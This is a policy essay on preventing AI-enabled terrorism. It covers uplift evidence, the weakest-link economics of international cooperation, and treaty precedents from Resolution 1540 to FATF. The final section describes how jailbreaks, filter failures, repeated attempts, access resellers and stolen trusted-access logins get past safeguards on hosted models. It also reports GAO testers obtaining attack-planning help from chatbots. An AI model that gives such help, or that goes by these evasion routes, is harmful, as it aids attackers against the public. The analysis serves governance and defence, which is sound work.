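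Sometimes the AI use had little to do with carrying out the crime. The man suspected of starting the 2025 fire in Pacific Palisades, California, had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. Neither would have made a fire easier to start. The attacker who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses with AI features in preparing and carrying out the attack, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). He drove a truck into a crowd, a method terrorists had used many times before.

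In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got information useful for planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO made no controlled comparison with ordinary web searches, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* points out, so its results do not measure uplift. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark does not measure uplift either, though its developers judged that almost a third of the models' answers gave meaningful help.

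#### Faster, or more dangerous?

Several terrorism analysts think AI mostly helps groups do familiar things faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, December 2025) reported that militant groups were experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it.

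Terrorists' preference for cheap and reliable tools is a good reason to doubt that most of them will attempt biological weapons. The same preference could also lead them to use AI, because chatbots are now cheap and fairly reliable. Broekaret and Clarke, in *Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, reject both panic and complacency. They note that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda are highly decentralised and inspire many attackers whom they never train, so anything that makes planning easier is especially useful to them.

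Small improvements can also add up to a new ability. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that AI played an important role in teaching them to weaponise drones. Some interviewees said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but she describes its AI use as conventional. Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, and a colleague at the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded in March 2026 that AI's contribution to the malicious use of explosives was unclear and probably limited.

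An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The argument is sound if the aim is to reduce the violence that AI is most likely to assist this year. It offers less support for the claim that one person could do what once took a state, because a better bomb might kill dozens more people but would not kill millions.

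### Predicting the first major attack

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, imagine that such an attack has already happened and ask which mistakes would have allowed it. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper on 15 October 2026. It examines the choices of developers, distributors and governments, outlines two hypothetical scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it and her fieldwork are not wholly independent evidence.

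In the paper, a "major" event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper explained that these figures come from existing laws on frontier AI. The threshold is far below the catastrophes Bostrom discusses, so an attack could exceed it without providing any evidence about whether an individual could cause a pandemic.

In his interview, Casper said that the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards. He thinks a company can make a hosted model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse by combining careful training, filters and user monitoring. An attack using a well-protected model would count against his prediction, but people may disagree about whether the model was well protected, since a successful attack would itself make the safeguards look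 poor. Independent experts could make the prediction easier to test by rating the leading models' safeguards in advance.

Casper is less precise about timing. He thinks something will eventually happen, and that the risk is credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now". The first claim can never be proved wrong, because an attack could always come later. His estimate that open-weight models could match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by around Christmas is more useful, because researchers can check it by testing the models.

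### What is shown, plausible and conjectural

There is no public evidence of a mass-casualty attack that would have failed or killed far fewer people without AI. The New Orleans attack killed many people and involved an AI-enabled device, but there is no sign that the AI features made it deadlier. Juelich thinks governments have underestimated terrorists' use of AI, but she also writes that none of the cases she knows of was a catastrophic mass-casualty attack.

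The evidence that AI helps malicious actors is strongest for hacking. AI agents have broken into real systems, and criminals and state-backed groups have both used AI to do work that once took more people. Terrorist groups' use of AI is also well documented, but its effect on how many people they kill is not.

Current models could plausibly give real help to a skilled team working on a biological weapon, or help a lone hacker disrupt an essential service, but neither has been shown yet. Whether they would help a complete beginner work on a biological weapon is less certain. The only large trial found no increase in completed work, though it could easily have missed a moderate one.

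The claim that a lone beginner could now use AI to cause a pandemic remains conjecture, as does the claim that practical obstacles will continue to prevent this as models improve. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate would do more to settle the question than another set of exam scores.

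## Does prevention need more than one country?

If an attacker and the AI model they use are both abroad, the country under attack has little power over either, however well it polices its own residents and regulates its own AI companies. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that adopts it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report with project leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, likewise argues that one country's rules cannot easily constrain AI and that no country can stay unaffected.

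Cooperation between governments is slow and expensive, however, and *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* points out that many AI issues do not need it. It lists four reasons for states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, people or companies that move to escape strict rules, governments with unequal ability to regulate, and a need for different countries' systems to work together. At least the first three apply to misuse. The amount of cooperation needed to prevent misuse depends largely on whether one careless country can undo the work of all the others.

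### Weakest links

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, while under a best-shot rule the largest does.

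In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian illustrates the difference with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall's height varies and the enemy can cross at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, a single good builder is enough.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the same distinction to countries. One country could protect everyone by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, and Monaco emits too little to make a difference, as Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of the book. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because every country has to eliminate the disease. Barrett's paper *Global Disease Eradication* gives the example of smallpox, which returned to Botswana from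 South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

Suppose five countries each stop 99% of attempts to misuse AI and a sixth stops only 50%. If equal numbers of attackers operate in each country, the six countries together stop 90.8% of attempts. If attackers can choose where to operate, they all choose the sixth country, which stops only 50% of attempts. The table shows what happens if either a strong country or the weak one improves.

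| | Attackers spread evenly | Attackers choose the weakest country |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.8% stopped | 50% stopped |
| One strong country goes from 99% to 99.9% | 91.0% stopped | 50% stopped |
| The weak country goes from 50% to 75% | 95.0% stopped | 75% stopped |

A country with strong controls gains almost nothing by spending more on them if attackers can move to a country with weaker ones. Spending the same money in the weakest country could halve the number of successful attacks. Once that country catches up with the next weakest, both have to improve to reduce attacks further.

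Some attackers can't choose the weakest country, because they don't know which it is or can't operate there. If half of attackers can choose it and the other half are spread evenly across the six countries, the countries stop 70.4% of attempts. But the example is too optimistic if attackers can try repeatedly. Someone with a 50% chance of success each time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, compared with 5% if controls stop 99% of attempts.

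### Safety arbitrage

Chan calls it safety arbitrage when attackers choose the country with the weakest safeguards. They rarely need to travel, because opening an account with a foreign AI company or downloading a foreign model may be enough. The same thing happens between companies in one country. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release systems that malicious actors can exploit.

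Developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may also move their work to a country with fewer rules, according to an article from the United Nations University. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares this to offshore finance, in which a chain of companies in different countries can put an owner's wealth beyond the reach of tax authorities and courts. It gives the hypothetical example of a firm that uses a model with no protections to spread misinformation before a neighbouring country's election.

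The two kinds of movement can reinforce each other. If a country attracts developers by relaxing its rules, attackers everywhere get another lightly protected model. But loose rules weaken protection only if the country's models can help attackers more than a search engine can. Protection therefore depends on the weakest safeguards among capable models, and a country with no such models can have very loose rules for AI developers without putting anyone at much risk.

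The countries also don't need identical laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about international coordination in general, but stresses that governments need to close the gaps that arise when AI is developed and used across borders. In the six-country example, one government could license AI companies and another could make them pay for harm they fail to prevent. If both approaches stopped 99% of attempts, attackers would gain nothing by choosing one country over the other.

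### Tasks that one country can do for everyone

Keeping malicious actors away from dangerous models is close to a weakest-link problem, but much other prevention work is not. If one company patches a flaw in widely used software, every user can install the patch. If one laboratory develops a vaccine, the whole world can use the design. A rich country can take on best-shot tasks like these without waiting for an agreement.

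In best-shot tasks, each country may wait for another to do the work, which economists call free riding. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to underprovide a best-shot good more severely, and a weakest-link good less severely, than a public good that depends on total effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which participants chose one after another. As predicted, free riding was greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule.

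Even after a vaccine has been designed, the number of doses depends on the total effort of all manufacturers, and one country's failure to control an outbreak can endanger the rest. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic analysis of Covid-19, concludes that a country that relaxes its measures and lets an outbreak grow harms all the others. Defence against a pandemic can therefore begin as a best-shot task and become a weakest-link one.

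Policing is harder for one country to do on others' behalf. A foreign intelligence agency can pass on a tip, but normally only the police where a suspect lives can make an arrest. Checks on laboratories and dangerous materials also depend on local inspectors. In his reply to Chan, Qi Haotian argues that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and materials that cross borders.

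### What governments stand to gain and lose

Governments have less reason to break a promise to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI than a promise to hold back in an arms race, where each gains by getting ahead of the other. If China prevents a terrorist group from using Chinese models, the United States is safer and China gives up little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that no country benefits when malicious actors gain capabilities. Governments that arm proxies are an exception, but even they have reason to fear a pandemic.

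A weakest-link problem also gives countries less reason to free ride, because a country that does less lowers everyone's protection, including its own. However, Varian shows that the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection for everyone. In his model, a larger and more varied group does worse because it is more likely to include someone who cares very little or finds the work very expensive.

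Suppose, for illustration, that in the model effort *x* stops a share 1 − e^(−*x*) of attacks and each unit of effort costs 1. One country values complete protection at 100 and the other at 2. In its own interest, the first would want to stop 99% of attacks and the second 50%. Under the weakest-link rule, both get 50%, and the first country has no reason to do more because its extra effort would not stop any more attacks.

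If the two countries instead maximised their combined gain, both would stop 98%. The first would be better off by about 45 and the second worse off by about 2.3. The first could therefore pay the second to cooperate and still keep most of the gain, so in this example the country that cares more should be willing to pay for safeguards abroad.

The smallpox programme shows that governments may fail to make such payments even when the benefits far exceed the costs. Barrett's *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) found that the global benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs (his earlier paper had put the ratio at about 90). Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, yet during the programme's first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The programme eventually succeeded, and CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* treats it as proof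 that competing world powers can find common ground.

AI misuse may be harder to prevent than smallpox. A country that let smallpox spread suffered from it, but if a country has lax AI rules, attackers may use its models mainly against people elsewhere. The country then has less reason to tighten its rules, and it may also earn money by keeping them lax. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri describes how companies can share their profits with a country that gives them favourable rules, which encourages governments to keep regulation light.

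Governments also value their AI industries for the geopolitical power they bring. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that this benefit will probably discourage adequate regulation, and opponents of AI rules already appeal to national competitiveness. A government might accept strict safeguards if its rivals did the same, but not if it expected them to use the opportunity to catch up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that even after a government agrees to cooperate on safety, the cooperation has to continue for years or decades, and an election can bring in leaders with other priorities.

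Rivals may also suspect that a safety rule is really meant to hold them back. The World Internet Conference report says that some countries seek strategic advantage "under the guise of 'technology control'" and that this zero-sum thinking leaves less room for cooperation. Its main examples are export controls. Joint work on safety could also advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opening to do harm, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

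Qi warns that rules focused on restriction could make it harder for poorer countries to develop their own AI industries. Many of these countries also lack the staff and laws to enforce strict rules. If a government wants to stop misuse but can't afford to, it needs money and training. Governments that profit from lax rules need a reason to change them.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to comply by imposing trade sanctions on those that refused, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change covered only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without cutting their emissions. Anomaly cautions that the treaties differed in more than their design, since the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. For AI, this suggests that governments will find it easier to agree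 on blocking a narrow set of requests about weapons, which costs companies little, than on banning open-weight models, which would heavily burden many users.

A narrow agreement would also avoid disputes about what counts as safe. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the idea of a public good fits AI safety as a whole. Anomaly argues that the idea works best for outcomes that people of any moral view can recognise as beneficial. Preventing an engineered pandemic clearly passes that test, but restricting what a chatbot says about politics does not.

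### Could a few countries do most of the work?

Most countries have no frontier AI company to regulate. Chan writes that American and Chinese companies develop and run the vast majority of the top models, and that those two countries also have the most powerful computing clusters. If an attacker needs one of the top models, most other governments' rules for AI developers hardly matter.

One government's rules can also protect people beyond its borders. An American company that blocks dangerous requests to a hosted model can block them from users in every country. If only two of the six countries in the earlier example had capable models, the level of protection would depend on the weaker of those two alone. An agreement between two governments is much easier to reach than one among six, let alone among nearly 200.

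A country could act without other countries' agreement while its companies were ahead of everyone else's. If they led by six months, strict safeguards would keep the newest dangerous capabilities from most attackers for about that long, provided nobody stole the models. Defenders could use that time to repair software or prepare vaccines. However, the country's companies might lose customers to foreign competitors with looser rules.

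The European Union has tried to extend its influence through its AI Act. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, its policymakers assumed that being first to regulate and having a large market would lead other jurisdictions to base their rules on the Act, which is known as the Brussels effect. This effect gives the EU some power over companies that want European customers, but much less over a developer who posts a model online for free and has no business in Europe to lose.

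A small coalition would be enough only if it included every country with sufficiently capable models, the models stayed on their providers' computers, and others couldn't build equivalents. A coalition without China would already fail the first condition. The second fails when a developer publishes a capable model's weights or a thief steals them, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The third gets harder to meet each year as the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls.

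After a capable open-weight model is released, the coalition can still protect newer hosted models. But stopping someone who has downloaded the open model depends more on the police where they live, the suppliers they buy from and the defences of the country they attack. This is why Zheng Lefeng, another of Chan's respondents, calls cooperation between the United States and China necessary but far from sufficient.

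Even a coalition with all the leading laboratories would need some outside help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that the AI hardware supply chain is global, so checking whether countries are keeping an agreement will probably require international cooperation. Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could therefore have an important role even if they have no frontier models.

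## What do agreements on other weapons and crimes teach?

Governments already have agreements meant to stop private attackers from getting weapons, moving money and breaking into computers. These agreements bind states, not the attackers themselves, and the states then have to pass laws, license companies and pay for police. The agreements differ most in whether anyone can find out that a state has failed to do this, and in what consequences it then faces.

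### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI misuse, because it deals with non-state actors and applies to every UN member. It requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all members when it sees a threat to international peace, so no government had to sign or ratify the resolution.

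The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 only after two shocks. Ahlström notes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that proliferation to non-state actors was not on the international agenda before the attacks of September 2001, even though Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve agent in Tokyo six years earlier. In February 2004, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology. The Council voted unanimously for the resolution less than three months later, much faster than states usually negotiate a treaty.

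The resolution applies to private people through national law. Governments must make it a crime to build, acquire or use these weapons, or to help or finance someone who does. They must also control dangerous materials at home and at the border, and companies have to comply with those controls. The delivery company DHL, for example, screens shipments, customers and suppliers, partly by checking them against UN, US and EU sanctions lists, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

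The checks on governments are weak. States report to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members, helped by a small group of experts. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains that the resolution does not provide for sanctions and that the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unless the government asks. They also can't tell a government which of its gaps is the most dangerous. The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws, but countries disagree about what is appropriate.

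By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported at least once, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. But governments describe their own actions in these reports, and progress on the laws themselves has been slow. Six of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control laws, UNODA reports. Of the 105 officials whom governments had named as contacts for the resolution, 34 replied to a survey, and many of those were unclear about their role. In March 2026, the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants it to supervise them less.

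The resolution has been more useful for getting help to governments that want it. In April 2026, Germany paid for a workshop in Costa Rica where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on a national plan. A weakest-link problem requires this kind of payment, though this one was tiny.

Some governments also objected to how the Council made the rules. India complained that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for the whole world, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Governments would make the same complaint about a Council resolution on AI, with more force, because two of the Council's permanent members are home to most of the leading AI companies.

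### Nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements to detect missing material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, supports the treaty with guidelines on which goods its members should sell and on what conditions, but these are not legally binding. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material also supports the treaty, by requiring its members to guard the material against theft and sabotage. These rules reach private companies through national licences, which set out what the companies must count and guard and what they may export.

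The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but it reports them to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Its best-known case, Iran, shows how much inspectors depend on tips. They confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran later reduced its compliance.

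No non-state actor is known to have built a nuclear bomb. Zheng Lefeng, in his reply to Chan, credits the nonproliferation regime with an "indirect yet effective" restraint on such groups, indirect because the regime mainly targeted states. The regime is only part of the explanation, because fissile material is so hard to make that few groups would have managed it anyway. Khan's network also traded nuclear technology for years despite the rules.

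### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each ban a whole class of weapon and require member states to ban private individuals from making it. The second requirement matters because countries may not pass such laws in time on their own. Japan outlawed making sarin only after Aum Shinrikyo had used it on the Tokyo subway.

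Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits chemical plants, investigates alleged attacks and has verified the destruction of members' declared stockpiles. It could not stop Syria, a member, from using chemical weapons, but it investigated the attacks, and the other members suspended some of Syria's rights. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* reports that the convention had 193 parties at the end of 2022, with only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside it.

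A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member, which defectors revealed. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine. Council members found the evidence unconvincing and voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI regards the episode as disinformation that damaged the convention's credibility. The convention has no inspectors, so it had no neutral body of its own to send to check the claims.

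Attempts to give the BWC a verification system have failed. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected an earlier proposal partly because inspections could expose companies' proprietary information. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that every country could trust. His administration does not appear to have published a design. In another reply to Chan, written after the speech, the foreign-policy scholar Michael O'Hanlon still described verification of the convention as "elusive".

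Even a good design would do only part of what preventing misuse requires. AI might help inspectors compare trade records, publications and satellite images and spot a government laboratory that doesn't fit its declared purpose. But a few people working in a rented building would leave far fewer traces, and no government would declare them. Aum Shinrikyo's chemical plant was a matter for the Japanese police, who had the power to search it. An agreement about malicious actors therefore has to check whether states enforce their own laws, which is a different task from looking for states' weapons.

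### Money laundering and terrorist financing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, works without a treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations on stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them. Governments write the recommendations into laws that require banks to identify their customers, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

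FATF checks compliance by peer review. Experts from other countries read a government's laws, visit the country, interview officials and banks, and publish a report. Since 2013 they have rated separately whether the right laws exist and whether they work. FATF can put a country that does badly on a public "grey list" for closer monitoring, and it puts the worst on a blacklist. Foreign banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier, so trade and borrowing become slower and more expensive. This pressure comes mostly from private companies protecting themselves, and FATF can trigger it without a Security Council vote.

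Wagman (2026), who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that FATF is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests, she writes, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. She says FATF has changed behaviour at scale and that more than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrencies.

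The evidence that the system reduces crime is much weaker. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report from a coalition of banks, public authorities and others against financial crime, says that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that recorded confiscations remain small and that nobody measures how much crime this prevents. The coalition has no obvious reason to criticize its own field. Wagman may be right that FATF changed what governments and banks do, but we can't infer from that how many crimes it prevented.

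FATF has not ended arbitrage either. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) points out that some countries apply the standards more effectively than others, and warns that launderers could use AI to search national laws for the weakest combination. The rules can also hurt honest people, because a bank that is unsure of the law may drop whole groups of customers to be safe. An AI company facing similar penalties might refuse to serve biologists, or entire countries.

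### Cybercrime

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, has been in force since 2004. It has about 80 parties, including the United States but not China or Russia. Members must criminalise acts such as breaking into a computer or damaging data. They must be able to order a company to preserve evidence before it disappears, and they must help with one another's investigations, partly through contact points that are open day and night. A committee of members reviews how each one applies the convention but can't penalise those that fall short.

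The UN Convention against Cybercrime imposes similar duties and could bring in countries that rejected the European one. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in 2025, as the Stimson Center notes. China and Russia have signed it. It takes effect after 40 states ratify it, and at the end of 2025 it was far short of that number, so it has no track record yet. Human-rights groups object that members must share electronic evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes criticising the government. A state may refuse a request that it believes is political persecution, but is not required to.

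Both conventions already apply to hacking with AI, because they define the crime by what the attacker does to the victim's computer. Suppose someone in one country uses a model hosted in another to attack a hospital in a third. Police in the hospital's country can ask for an order to preserve the attacker's conversations with the model, and then for the conversations themselves. Under the Budapest Convention, they could also seek electronic evidence of other crimes, such as a plot to make a biological weapon. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, no company would have conversations to preserve.

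The Budapest Convention also requires members to outlaw supplying a program designed mainly for hacking, if the supplier intends someone to use it for that. A general-purpose AI model is not designed mainly for hacking, so its developer commits no offence under this rule when a customer misuses it. Extending the rule to such models would mean making developers liable for carelessness, a much larger step.

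### Why model weights are not like plutonium

Zheng attributes the nuclear regime's success against non-state actors to three pillars:

- strict controls on critical materials and technologies
- export controls, security conventions and national duties that made governments regulate the companies and people under them
- agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable

He argues that nobody can simply apply these to AI. AI has low barriers to entry, has both civilian and military uses, and is already a mass-market product. Models, data and computing power are spread across private companies, often beyond effective state oversight. Limits on quantities and controls on materials therefore can't work as they did for nuclear weapons. He adds that AI also weakens ordinary counterterrorism, because investigators usually follow materials, money and chains of command, and a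 group that relies on AI may depend less on all three.

Control of materials is the pillar that transfers worst to AI. If a store should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium and holds 99, an inspector can see that a kilogram is missing, and the police can undo the theft by recovering it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so counting the company's files wouldn't reveal the theft. Recovering one stolen copy doesn't prove that there are no others. Any number of people can also use copies of the same weights, whereas a kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb.

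Nuclear materials and AI models also differ in who has a good reason to own them. Few organisations outside the nuclear industry and research need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so an unfamiliar buyer is suspicious, but millions of people have lawful uses for a capable AI model. O'Hanlon writes that computers and biological laboratories also lack the large, distinctive footprint that made other weapons easier to monitor.

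These differences are smallest before a developer releases a model's weights. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the weights of a hosted model are stored in a limited number of data centres. Guards, access logs and staff checks can protect those weights much as they protect a uranium store. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for AI rules with enforceable commitments and inspections. It proposes governing computing power, which, unlike weights, is physical and countable.

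Banking is the closer comparison for hosted models. Like AI services, money moves across borders in seconds and is mostly used lawfully. A private company sees each transaction and can refuse it, much as an AI provider can with its customers' requests. An open-weight model is more like cash, because its owner can use it without going through an intermediary.

The third pillar, a shared norm, is probably the easiest to build. No government wants to defend AI-assisted terrorism, and a norm against it can make states less willing to shelter or supply terrorists. Wasil and colleagues think a norm would not be enough, and that AI agreements will need strong verification because AI has so much strategic value. Their argument is convincing for limits on what states themselves may build, but less so for an agreement about misuse, where many failures will come from neglect or lack of money. Peer review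 can find those failures and assistance can fix some of them, though both would be far too weak against states that arm proxies.

### Resolution 1540, rewritten for AI

The table adapts each of the main duties of Resolution 1540 to AI. A "dangerous model" here is one that makes it meaningfully easier to obtain mass-casualty weapons or attack critical systems.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | Version for AI | Could outsiders check it? |
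|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors who seek these weapons | Give them no dangerous models, computing power or training | Rarely; secret help usually comes out through spies or defectors |
| Outlaw private work on the weapons, and helping or financing it | Outlaw using AI for such attacks, or knowingly supplying it for them | Yes for the text of the law; less so for its enforcement |
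| Account for dangerous items and secure them | Make developers record every copy of a dangerous model's weights and who can use it | Partly; auditors can read the records but can't find unrecorded copies |
| Protect the items physically | Protect data centres and weights from burglars, hackers and dishonest staff | Yes, with audits and staged break-ins, if the company lets auditors in |
| Police borders and illicit trafficking | Investigate trade in stolen models and answer foreign requests for evidence | Partly; reviewers can time the answers, but customs officers can't see a download |
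| Control exports and check end users | License transfers of weights abroad and check customers before giving them dangerous capabilities | Yes for hosted models; no for weights that anyone can download |

Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw private work on biological weapons by any method, with or without AI. Its controls also cover "related materials", which include technology that is on a country's own control list and could help someone design these weapons. On a plain reading, a government that put an AI tool for designing pathogens on its list would bring the tool under the resolution's existing duties. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks, so a version for AI would have to add them.

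The hardest part of the drafting would be defining which models count as dangerous. A list of AI models would be out of date within months, whereas a list of nuclear materials ages slowly because uranium enriched to a given level is the same substance every year. Users can also make any model more capable by giving it new tools or further training. Governments could instead define dangerous models by their test results and let technical experts revise the tests. They would need to avoid the consensus rule of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Critics accuse Russia of using that rule to block updates to the group's lists.

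Taken literally, the duty to account for and secure every copy would forbid publishing a dangerous model's weights. Many governments might accept that ban for a model that could help a novice start a pandemic. They would find it harder to accept for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since defenders want it as much as attackers do. The strictness of the agreement would depend on which models governments applied the ban to.

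AI is easier to check than plutonium in one respect, because an inspector can test a hosted model from another country without a visa or the provider's permission. If a provider blocks only 90% of dangerous requests, and each request has the same independent chance of getting through, the provider has about a 0.5% chance of blocking all 50 of an inspector's test requests. An inspector could therefore detect weak safeguards quickly and at little cost. However, the provider must not be able to recognise the tests, or it could block those and let other dangerous requests through.

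Governments would also have to choose how to adopt the rules. The Security Council could bind every state in a day, but any permanent member could veto the text. Michael Kratsios, the US delegate to a UN meeting on AI, said his government rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. An agreement that leaves each government to write and enforce its own law might avoid that objection. Resolution 1540 took this approach and had American support. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a pattern in which states start with narrow, practical measures and build on them later, and such an agreement would fit that pattern.

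A peer-review scheme modeled on FATF's could start with a few willing countries and no treaty. Wagman proposes rewarding compliance with market access and cooperation, and steadily increasing the penalties for non-compliance. Being listed by FATF hurts a country because it can hardly trade without foreign banks. Losing access to the best hosted AI models would be a weaker threat, because the country could download open-weight models a few months behind them.

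## How can malicious actors be kept from the most capable models?

The provider of a hosted model has several protections against malicious actors, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and closing accounts. Each protection sometimes fails, and a banned user can switch to another provider or download an open-weight model.

### Safeguards on hosted models

Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers, may still stop an attacker who tricks the model.

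Suppose the filters catch 90% of what Astra fails to refuse. One request then has a 0.85% chance of getting through. If each try is independent, an attacker has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and about a 35% chance in 50. A real attacker would learn from failures and probably do better. The remaining layers matter largely because they limit how many tries an attacker gets.

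Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return with a new account. Many AI services ask only for an email address or phone number, although since 2025 OpenAI has required government ID from some developers who want to build software on its most advanced models. These checks fail when a customer resells access. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell Claude through intermediaries overseas. Anthropic might know who the reseller is but not who wrote a request.

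A provider can't refuse everything that might help an attacker, because defenders ask many of the same questions. A hospital's security team and a criminal both want to know where the hospital's software is weak. Under trusted access, the provider gives dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Security companies apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme through a form, and OpenAI decides whether their work is a good fit. One tier, Daybreak Red, includes the model GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer of the riskier requests, according to Engadget. But someone who steals a trusted user's login gets a model with weaker safeguards than the public version.

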